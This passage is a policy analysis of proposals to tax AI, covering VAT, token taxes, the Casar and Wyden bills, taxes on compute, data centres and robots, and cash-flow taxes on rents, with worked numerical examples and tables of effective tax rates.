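VAT generally already applies to AI services in countries that have it. When a law firm uses AI to draft a private client's will, the firm reclaims the VAT on the AI and charges VAT on its whole fee. The state therefore taxes the value AI helped create without having to identify it. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes people who consider existing tools such as VAT sufficient, partly because they don't expect AI to displace many workers. But the argument for VAT is just as good if AI does displace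 them, because VAT applies to spending from any source of income.

Many European countries also tax the revenue of large online companies through digital services taxes. Korinek and Lockwood approve of such taxes on AI services if they apply only to what final consumers buy.

A levy on AI revenue is similar but usually covers sales to businesses too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested one in 2025, at perhaps 3% of what companies earn from their models. The press has called his idea a token tax, according to the news site CCPress. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the office of Senator Brian Schatz described a draft bill with a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue.

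A levy on AI companies' revenue could raise money before they make profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. But a revenue levy takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. At 3%, it would take 6% of the profit of a company with a 50% margin and 60% of the profit of a company with a 5% margin. It can also tax the same service twice, once when an AI company sells access to a software company and again when the software company sells its product.

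A 3% levy on AI companies' revenue could not replace taxes on wages. The US federal government raises about $3.9 trillion a year from taxing labour. For the levy to raise that much, AI companies would need annual revenue of $130 trillion, about four times US GDP.

### A token tax at the point of sale

Taxing tokens appeals to legislators because companies already count them. US Representative Greg Casar argued in The American Prospect, a political magazine, that a government could tax AI usage because companies track it to bill their largest customers.

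Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) set out in *Position* how a token tax might work and which technical problems researchers would have to solve first. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it billed for tokens. The tax would go to the customer's country, wherever the data centre was. It would apply only to final consumption, and companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax due. It would first compare the AI company's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model, in a "black-box" audit. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on how many tokens a model of that type normally uses. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, which has used official "norm" values in taxing oil. As a last resort, a "white-box" audit would require the AI company to show outside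 auditors how its model produced the output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the black-box audits or set the standard amounts reliably. For now, the tax would depend on white-box audits, which are hard to require by law because they expose companies' intellectual property.

An AI company could cheat by splitting the same text into fewer tokens for the tax authority than for the customer, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or under-reporting the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would give the same duties to a company that owns both the model and the cloud, such as Google, so it would audit itself. A business that ran a freely available model on its own chips would have no cloud company to report on it, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

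Much of this checking would be unnecessary if the tax really were a percentage of the price. Officials could use invoices and bank records to find out how much customers paid, and would not need to know how many tokens customers received. A company that exaggerated its token count to overcharge customers would also increase its tax bill. Token counts would matter mainly for services that a company gave away or bundled with other products.

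### A fixed charge or a percentage

Irwin and colleagues do not consistently treat the token tax as a percentage of the price. They prefer it to a tax on computation because, if a company finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, the computation tax halves but the token tax stays the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would also halve if competition passed the saving on to customers and halved the price.

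The table compares a fixed charge of $0.10 per million tokens with a tax of 10% of the price. The figures are illustrative and leave out how customers would react to the tax.

| | Tokens sold (trillions) | Price per million | Customers' spending | Revenue from fixed charge | Revenue from 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000m | $100m | $100m |
| Each token holds twice as much text | 500 | $2.00 | $1,000m | $50m | $100m |
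| Tasks need a tenth of the tokens but cost the same | 100 | $10.00 | $1,000m | $10m | $100m |
| Price falls 90%, use grows tenfold | 10,000 | $0.10 | $1,000m | $1,000m | $100m |
| Price falls 90%, use doubles | 2,000 | $0.10 | $200m | $200m | $20m |

The fixed charge loses half its revenue when tokens become longer, and 90% when models need fewer of them, even though customers spend as much as before. AI companies decide how long a token is, so they could reduce their tax without changing their service. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum think tank, told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". Irwin and colleagues are less worried, because a company that used fewer tokens would also use less energy, which may be good for the environment. But the state would still lose revenue.

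When prices fall, the fixed charge becomes too heavy instead. It rises from 10% of the price to 100%, so customers pay twice the pre-tax price. Many would stop buying or run models on their own chips, so the tenfold growth in the table would probably not happen. Legislators would have to keep cutting the charge to prevent this.

A fixed charge per token also doesn't vary with the token's value, so a page of jokes could bear as much tax as a medical diagnosis. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages, so speakers of those languages would pay more for the same service unless officials set a separate rate for each language, as Irwin and colleagues suggest.

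A percentage tax collects 10% of spending in every row, so its revenue falls when people spend less on AI. In the last row, it falls by 80%. Customers would presumably spend the saved $800 million on other things, which VAT would tax but a special tax on AI would not.

### Whether to tax business use

Machines replace paid work mainly inside businesses, so a token tax that exempts business use would exempt most of the activity that reduces the state's revenue from taxing wages. If businesses bought 80% of all tokens, a 10% tax on the rest would raise revenue equal to only 2% of total spending on AI.

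In a country with VAT, the exemption matters less, because the state taxes what those businesses sell to consumers. The token tax then amounts to a higher rate of VAT on AI that people buy directly, and it is hard to see why an AI tutor should be taxed more than a human one. The United States has no VAT, so at the federal level the exemption would leave most AI use subject only to taxes on profits.

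Some supporters want to tax business use of AI to slow the replacement of workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argues that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". OnLabor, a blog about labour law, points out that companies can typically deduct the cost of AI from their taxable profits but must pay payroll tax on their employees.

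That comparison is incomplete, because companies deduct wages too. The main difference for a company that rents AI is that it avoids the payroll tax, which costs American employers 7.65% of most wages. A tax of 2% or 3% on AI would close less than half of that gap. It would also raise costs for businesses that use AI for work no employee has ever done.

### The Casar bill

On 6 August 2026 Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever was greater. These rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeded 5%. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, the bill measures unemployment using U-4, which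 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them.

Both rates are percentages of value, so the tax avoids the problems of a fixed charge. It is mostly a tax on revenue. A company that sold all its tokens at market value would always pay the 3%. At the lowest rates, a company would owe more under the token calculation only if its revenue were less than two thirds of its tokens' market value, for example because it gave many of them away. If it processed tokens worth $900 million but earned $300 million, it would owe $18 million instead of $9 million.

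The bill would tax AI companies on their sales to businesses, unlike the design by Irwin and colleagues. It also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Officials would have to establish why the company had adopted the model, and the company could say that it wanted better service.

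All the revenue would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to create jobs in areas such as child care and housing. People in these jobs would count as employed, so a successful programme would lower the tax rate that paid for it. The trigger would also work poorly under mass automation, because U-4 leaves out people who have retired early or no longer want a job. It could stay low even if most adults had stopped working.

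Gordon and Patel, who also favour broader taxes on capital in their work on federal debt, warned in August that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that they think it would slow adoption but might not raise enough to address the national debt. The low rates in Casar's bill support their doubts about revenue, although Casar aims to pay for jobs rather than reduce the debt.

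Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists plans for bills on electricity costs, safety testing and legal liability, but not a tax on AI. Any AI legislation is unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

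Casar will have some influence over what Democrats propose. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker.

### The British proposal

In IPPR's August paper, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell also proposes a token tax, to "directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models". He thinks it would probably need international cooperation, because governments would have to audit AI companies consistently. A tax set as a percentage of the price would reduce the need for such audits, since Britain's tax authority could calculate it from sales to British customers. But Britain already charges 20% VAT on consumers' AI subscriptions, so a token tax would need to cover business use to add much revenue.

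The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports that IPPR is close to the leadership team of the prime minister, Andy Burnham. That may help the token tax get a hearing in government, but the idea has received little attention elsewhere. In November, Ansell (2026) recalled in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* that the newspapers had mostly attacked a small tax increase that the same IPPR paper proposed for better-off pensioners who still work.

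## Taxing compute, data centres and robots

Several American proposals would tax the inputs to AI, such as chips, data centres and the electricity they use. Businesses use nearly all of these inputs to produce something else. The production-efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971, gives economists a strong argument against taxing such inputs.

### Why economists advise against taxing inputs

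Suppose an agency can translate a manual with $80 of compute or $100 of human work, and competition keeps its price equal to its cost. A 30% tax on compute would raise the cost of using compute to $104, so the agency would use people. Customers would pay $100 instead of $80, and the state would collect nothing from the tax.

Suppose the state instead taxes translations at 20%, however the agency makes them. The agency uses compute and charges $96, of which the state gets $16. Customers and the state are both better off, because the agency no longer spends $100 of resources on a job that needs only $80.

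Diamond and Mirrlees showed that the argument is general. Taxes on finished goods can change consumer prices in the same way as a tax on an input, but the input tax also changes how firms produce, so they get less from the same labour, land and machines. A government can therefore abolish the input tax, adjust the taxes on finished goods to keep consumer prices the same, and have some output left over.

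In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) applies this to AI. Compute is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it would make all of them more expensive. Albrecht repeats Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The same reasoning counts against a tax on robots.

But the example assumes that the human work costs society $100, which is true only if the translator could produce that much elsewhere. If the translator would otherwise be unemployed, using compute saves society much less. The theorem also assumes that the government can tax every good and every type of income at its own rate. The better arguments for taxing machines start from cases where these assumptions are false.

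### When a tax on machines makes sense

Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on compute and robots as a secondary source of revenue where evasion or other constraints limit the consumption tax. A general tax on capital would probably work better, since a tax on compute alone would push investors towards other, less useful equipment.

Redistribution may also discourage work. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) study a government that wants to help people in routine jobs but can observe only what each person earns. Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and an engineer earns $80 an hour. If the government makes a generous payment to everyone who earns $800 a week, the engineer can qualify by working only ten hours, which limits how generous the payment can be.

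Robots replace clerks and make engineers more productive, so a tax on robots narrows the gap between their wages. If the tax left clerks earning $22 an hour and engineers $76, an engineer would have to work almost 12 hours to match a clerk's pay for a 40-hour week. The government could then give clerks a little more before engineers began to cut their hours.

In a model fitted to US data, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best robot tax is small and temporary. It is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers who can no longer change occupation. After they retire, the government does better to encourage young people to train for non-routine jobs. The tax is not meant to replace lost revenue, because automation increases total tax revenue in this model. If machines replaced engineers as well as clerks, there would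 be no wage gap between them for the tax to narrow and no non-routine jobs for young people to train for.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) make a different case, based on their estimates of existing US tax rates. They estimate that the tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and that the 2017 tax cuts reduced it to 5%, far below the rate on labour. The best rates in their model are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, so companies automate some tasks only because taxes make workers expensive.

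If Congress could not change those rates, Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax of about 10% on capital that takes over human tasks. A company would then automate a task only if this cut its costs by more than 10%. The translation agency would still automate if compute cost $80, but would keep the translator if it cost $95. Society would then lose $5 of resources but keep someone in work, which is a net gain in their model because taxes and other frictions already hold employment too low. In the model, the tax raises employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 percentage points.

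A compute tax is a poor substitute for this automation tax because it also raises the cost of work that no person could do. Albrecht reports that Restrepo opposes it, asking, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects to the automation tax too, arguing that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook the useful work that people do after a machine takes over their old task. This is a good objection as long as there are other jobs for those people to do.

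Under mass automation, an automation tax would have little effect on employment, because few tasks would cost about the same whether done by people or machines. If a translator charged $100 for a manual that compute could translate for $10, only a tax above 900% would make the translator cheaper.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the technologies that companies develop. A tax on machines that replace people makes it more profitable to invent tools that help people produce more. If redistribution cost nothing, a government would favour the most productive technology, as Korinek and Stiglitz showed in a 2022 presentation. Steering innovation is more beneficial when the safety net is less efficient. The gains from steering grow at first as technology devalues labour, but shrink past a certain threshold, after which governments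 should rely more on redistribution. Steering should then aim at human well-being, for example by making the things people consume cheaper.

Some supporters of a compute tax mainly want to slow automation. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", according to Albrecht. Slowing automation can be efficient if automation harms third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that a company that lays off workers also deprives other companies of customers, and has no reason to take that loss into account. Albrecht answers that compute may also benefit third parties, which would justify a subsidy, but doubts that anyone knows enough to set one. A tax that slowed automation would raise less from compute, but the state would keep more of its revenue from taxes on wages.

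### How US law treats machines and workers

The 2017 tax law let companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they bought it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. This is called full expensing, or bonus depreciation. The share they could deduct at once fell to 80% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, and was due to reach zero in 2027. Congress restored the full deduction permanently in 2025.

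Economists measure the result with the marginal effective tax rate, the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes in tax. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) gives the formula as (ρ − s)/ρ, where ρ is the return an investment must earn before tax and s is the return savers require after tax. If a data centre has to earn 6% to give savers 5%, the rate is 1/6, or about 17%. A negative rate means the tax system subsidises the investment. The figures in the table are for corporate investment and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

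| Type of investment | Before the 2025 law | After the 2025 law | After the 2025 law, if funded by debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −21.2% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 2.8% |

The law made only small changes to workers' existing income tax rates, so it widened the tax gap between labour and equipment. But the Congressional Research Service expects the expensing changes to increase investment by only about 1.4%. Tax is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of the data-centre boom.

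In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, written for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a $500,000 machine that a company pays for over ten years with an employee who earns the same total over the same period. The company deducts $500,000 and saves $105,000 in tax either way, but with the machine it gets the whole saving in the first year. At 5% interest, getting the saving earlier is worth about $20,000.

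The comparison overstates the tax advantage of machines, because the company must either borrow the $500,000 or pay it at the start. A company that pays cash for a machine deducts each dollar when it spends it, as it does with wages. Full expensing favours machines mainly when the company borrows, because it can then deduct the interest as well as the price. Wamhoff and colleagues want Congress to limit interest deductions sharply, which would address this problem directly, but the payroll tax would still give companies a reason to prefer machines.

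### What governments forgo

Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The Texas exemption cost the state $5 million to $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, $150 million in 2023 and $1.3 billion this year, according to Development Docket's *Texas Losing $3.1 Billion in Data Center Tax Revenue* (2026). The state comptroller expects it to cost at least $3.1 billion over the next two years. Joan Huffman, who chairs the Texas Senate's finance committee, plans a bill to repeal or limit the exemption. Virginia's exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

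The production-efficiency theorem partly supports these exemptions, because servers are an input and a sales tax ideally wouldn't apply to inputs. But it doesn't justify exempting data centres while other businesses pay sales tax on their equipment.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute expects companies to build data centres in the United States without the subsidies, according to Leddy. He may be right about the country as a whole, but a state that ends its subsidies alone risks losing projects to other states. All the states would gain revenue if they ended them together. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls for federal action.

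Some states have acted anyway. Virginia's Senate finance committee proposed in June to keep the exemption but charge data centres a fee on their diesel generators. Faivre and Cen note that the state's lawmakers have since approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to figures that Ramzanali cites. The total covers all their business, not just AI. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. Companies would still deduct the full cost of their chips, but later. Much of the revenue would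 therefore be tax that the government would otherwise collect later, although delaying the deductions matters more while investment keeps growing.

### Wyden's tax on data centres

Senator Ron Wyden released a broader plan in August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). It would end bonus depreciation and two other tax breaks for new data centres. It would also charge operators a "low single-digit" percentage of the revenue from their US data centres and prioritise people harmed by AI when distributing the money. The staff estimate that large technology companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026 and conclude that the companies need no encouragement.

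Companies that run their own models make no sale to tax, so the plan would set a minimum revenue for the largest operators and customers, based on their costs plus a profit markup. It would tax either this minimum or their actual revenue, whichever was higher. If a data centre cost $500 million a year to run and the markup were 20%, its minimum revenue would be $600 million. At a 3% tax rate, the operator would owe $18 million even if it sold nothing.

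The plan exempts small local operators, small corporate IT departments and internet infrastructure. For all but the largest companies, it also exempts the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024. Data centres in space would pay the tax on services to US customers, but the staff have not decided how to treat data centres in other countries.

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that a revenue tax, combined with existing taxes, could take a data centre's entire profit. The estimate uses a Tax Foundation model of an established $1 billion data centre with revenue of $220 million and a pretax profit of 15%, or $33 million. Existing federal, state and local taxes take between 24% of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. Most of this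 is tax on property and electricity. A 3% revenue tax would cost another $6.6 million, or 20% of profit, bringing the total in Santa Clara to 100%.

Santa Clara is the only one of the model's 12 places that reaches 100% on these assumptions. With a 10% margin, four places would exceed 100%. The calculation assumes that the operator cannot pass any of the tax on to customers, although a price increase of about 3% would cover it. It also leaves out the exemption for older assets, which would reduce the tax bill for many established centres. Santa Clara already has many data centres, which suggests that their margins are higher than 15% or that the location is very valuable to them.

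Michel is right, however, that the tax would weigh most on the least profitable operators, even though the plan aims to tax the largest companies. The revenue would also be small. If $700 billion of new data centres earned revenue at the same ratio as in Michel's example, a 3% tax would raise about $4.6 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of federal revenue from taxes on labour.

### Warren's tax on energy

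In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Warren (2026) proposes an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more, but gives no rate. A House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas estimates that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable electricity. Raising as much from the same electricity as federal taxes on labour do would require a rate of about $22 per kilowatt-hour, more than a hundred times what American households usually pay.

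An energy tax is easier to justify as a charge for harm. If data centres push up other customers' bills or pollute the air, a tax equal to that cost makes the economy more efficient, so the production efficiency objection does not apply. But the rate then depends on the size of the harm, not on how much revenue the state needs. Regulators can also charge data centres directly for some of these costs. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

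### How the tax bases compare

The table compares the main candidates. The revenue figures come from the calculations above and assume that companies do not cut back in response.

| What the state taxes | Ease of measurement | Ability to move abroad | Likely revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Easy in large data centres, hard elsewhere | High for new equipment | Small now, but large if machines do most work |
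| Data-centre revenue | Hard when a company serves itself | High for new centres | About $4.6 billion a year at 3%, for one year's construction |
| Electricity | Easy with a meter | High for new centres | $1.76 billion a year at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Land and buildings | Fairly easy, and local officials already do it | None for land, low for existing buildings | Significant for local governments |
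| Robots and automation | Very hard | Moderate | Uncertain, and lower if the tax saves jobs |
| Chip imports | Easy at the border | High, because companies can install chips elsewhere | Small if data centres are exempt |

Robots are the hardest of the three to define. A call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots is a clear case of automation replacing workers, but Wamhoff and colleagues give the less clear example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer lawyers without dismissing anyone. A new company that never had employees would have replaced nobody, so a tax on layoffs would favour it over older competitors.

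AI computing is similarly hard to define for tax purposes, because the same chip can train a language model or render a video game. Albrecht expects companies to relabel their computing to escape any narrow definition. Officials could avoid this by taxing all computing in large data centres, but the tax would then have little to do with AI. An electricity tax raises the same problem of separating AI from other uses, and Wamhoff and colleagues add that utilities do not meter power that a data centre generates on site. Governments could require meters for that power.

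A more lasting difficulty is that companies can move their computing abroad. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warns that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". Companies cannot move a finished data centre, but they replace its chips every few years and can put the next ones in another country. Wyden's staff think that America's lead in data centres, along with non-tax barriers to moving, may keep much of the industry at home. That is plausible for a tax of a few per cent, but less so for one large enough to replace taxes on wages.

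Ramzanali also lists chip tariffs and export fees as options. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres, so it does not tax most of the chips used in the domestic boom. Removing the exemption would raise more revenue, but it would also give companies a reason to install the chips abroad and sell computing to Americans from there.

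According to Albrecht, Korinek thinks a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" but make little difference. Even a 10% tax on all of this year's $700 billion in spending would raise only $70 billion, less than 2% of what the federal government gets from taxing labour. But compute would make up a much larger share of an economy in which machines did most of the work, so the same rate would raise far more.

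## Taxing profits, rents and AI capital

A tax on compute takes the same amount from a chip that barely pays for itself as from one that earns a monopoly profit. A tax on profits can take much more from the second chip without making the first unprofitable, if the state shares the cost of investments as well as the income from them.

### A tax that leaves the normal return alone

Under a cash-flow tax, a company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately and later pays tax on all the income from the investment. It cannot deduct interest. If its deductions exceed its income, the state refunds the tax on the difference.

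Suppose two data centres each cost $1,000 million and investors need a return of 8%. Each centre earns all its income after one year and is then worth nothing. One earns $1,080 million, which covers its cost and the normal return of 8%. The other has the only site with enough electricity and earns $1,200 million. The tax rate is 50%.

| $ million | Normal return only | Normal return and rent |
|---|---|---|
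| Cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tax saved or refunded at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Company's own money | 500 | 500 |
| Income after a year | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Tax on that income | 540 | 600 |
| What the company keeps | 540 | 600 |
| Return on the company's own money | 8% | 20% |

The state in effect pays for half of each data centre and gets half of the income. It recovers its $500 million plus 8% from the ordinary centre, which is just a normal return. It gets $60 million more from the other centre, which is half of that centre's $120 million in rent. Both companies still have a reason to build. A conventional 50% tax on profit would leave the ordinary centre with a return of only 4%, and nobody would build it.

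The result holds for any tax rate τ below 100%. If an investment costs I and brings in R after a year, and the normal return is r, its value to the company after tax is:

(1 − τ) × [R/(1 + r) − I]

The tax takes some of a worthwhile project's value but never all of it, so in theory the rate could be very high. In practice, managers who kept only a tenth of each extra dollar would have little reason to control costs or look for better projects.

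The ban on deducting interest is essential. If the owner of the ordinary centre borrowed the whole $1,000 million at 8% and deducted the $80 million in interest, the state would collect $40 million less and be subsidising the project. American companies can now combine full expensing with interest deductions, so their debt-funded equipment has a negative tax rate.

### Losses and risk

Korinek and Lockwood warn that a cash-flow tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult. US law doesn't treat them alike, because a company without profits gets no refund and has to carry its loss forward to later years. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) explain in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that since 2017, past losses can offset only 80% of a company's taxable income in any year.

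Under that rule, a new company that built the ordinary data centre would get no refund at the start. A year later it could offset $864 million of its $1,080 million in income and would owe $108 million on the rest, leaving it with $972 million, less than it invested. An established company could deduct the cost from its other profits immediately and would still earn 8%. A cash-flow tax without refunds therefore favours companies that are already large and profitable.

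Tax refunds for losses would be hard to defend politically. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a refund on that loss would be about $4.4 billion. A government could instead add interest to the losses that companies carry forward, but this wouldn't help companies that failed before making a profit.

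Risk makes it hard to tell which profits are rent. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion on developing a model. Nine earn nothing, and the tenth earns $10.8 billion. Investors as a group have made 8%, so if that is the normal return, there is no rent, despite the winner's large profit. A windfall tax that took half of the winner's profit above the normal return would raise $4.86 billion. That would leave investors with $5.94 billion from the $10 billion they spent, and they would not have invested if they had expected the tax. A 50% cash-flow tax with full refunds avoids this problem, because the state would also have paid half the cost of the nine failures.

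Korinek and Lockwood see a place for windfall taxes on returns above a set rate, particularly once AI dominates the economy. They also argue that if a government cannot distinguish rent from the normal return and cannot raise its consumption tax further, it should tax all capital income at a single rate, higher than if there were no rents. Uncertainty about which profits are rent is therefore a weak reason to leave capital untaxed.

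### Whether AI companies earn lasting rents

A tax on rents will raise little if competition eliminates them. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) suggests that AI could bring large gains to the firms that capture the market while others fall behind. So far the evidence from companies' accounts is mixed.

*Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin is above 80%. That figure leaves out the cost of training models and the revenue Anthropic shares with partners such as Amazon. A company has to train a model before it can sell access to it, so much of the margin is a return on earlier spending rather than monopoly profit.

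Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which includes training costs, was −13% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It fell to 11% in the third (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). These figures overstate its profitability because they exclude the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. OpenAI is further from making a profit, and its losses grew in the second quarter (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*).

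Falling prices also suggest that no single model earns rents for long. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls 10- to 13-fold a year. Nicolas accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that a company can still profit by staying ahead of its rivals. If so, the company's rents are temporary, and to renew them it has to spend much of what it earns from one model on developing the next. A heavy tax on the profits from each new model would then reduce spending on its successor.

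Some of the money goes to suppliers instead. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times that cost, mainly because it had to buy expensive short-term compute. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 17.8% to 32.9% in a year, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (凤凰网, 2026). *Nvidia’s Tax Bill Shows It’s Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had US pretax income of $123 billion in its latest financial year. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing the producers of compute is efficient to the extent that their profits are monopoly rents. But some of these profits may come from a shortage that new factories will end.

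Investors expect much larger profits in future. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and press reports in October said it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors would value a company at more than ten times the money put into it only if they expected it to earn far more than a normal return on that money. They could be wrong, and some of the earliest investors' gain is a reward for risk. But a government that designed a tax on rents now would have it in place if the investors turned out to be right.

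### What technology companies pay now

The table shows how much federal income tax five large technology companies paid on their US profits in 2025. The rates for the first four come from *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a database from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which wants higher taxes on corporations. Gardner gives the figures for Nvidia.

| | US profit ($bn) | Tax at 21% ($bn) | Tax paid ($bn) | Effective rate |
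|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.9% |
| Nvidia | 123 | 25.8 | 19 | 15.5% |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 21.2 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 18.7 | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| Meta | 79.4 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 3.6% |

Together they paid about 7% of their US profits in tax. The average for 706 profitable US corporations was 10.4%, the lowest that ITEP has found in more than 40 years of studies. These rates cover only profits that companies report in the United States, so they exclude any tax that companies avoid by booking profits abroad.

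A single year gives an exaggerated picture, because some of the tax breaks only delay payment and others will not recur. Faster depreciation saved Microsoft $12 billion but will reduce its later deductions for the same equipment. Research expensing saved Meta $12.6 billion, and its rate would have been about 19% without it. Wamhoff and Gardner explain that the 2025 tax law in effect let large companies deduct research costs from earlier years that they could not deduct at the time. Amazon's federal income tax bill was $9 billion in 2024, before the law passed, according to Thomson Reuters. TechSpot reports average corporate tax rates over a decade of 20.4% for Microsoft, 19.6% for Amazon and 15.4% for Meta, although these are not directly comparable with ITEP's federal rates.

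A well-designed cash-flow tax would also collect little from companies in the middle of a construction boom, so the test is whether the state gets the money later. Wamhoff and Gardner point out that a company can postpone the tax for a very long time if it keeps investing, which amounts to an interest-free loan from the government. An economy that kept building data centres, as in the AGI-centred stage, would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

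Other tax breaks are permanent. Alphabet saved $3.9 billion through a lower rate on income from foreign sales of products based on patents and other intangible assets, and $2.1 billion through research credits. Companies can also deduct more for employees' stock options than they report to investors as a cost, which saved Meta $4.3 billion. The state recovers some of that, because employees generally owe income tax on their gains from the options.

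A 15% minimum tax was supposed to prevent very low rates. It applies to the profits that companies report to shareholders, if those profits average more than $1 billion a year. But Congress made exceptions for depreciation, and the Treasury has proposed another for research deductions from earlier years. Meta had said the minimum tax would reduce its savings from the 2025 law by about $16 billion. Wamhoff and Gardner think the proposed exception may let Meta keep most of that.

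AI developers that make losses pay no federal corporate income tax, but Anthropic is close to making a profit. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss was only $693 million, as Nolan reports. Taxable profit differs from both measures.

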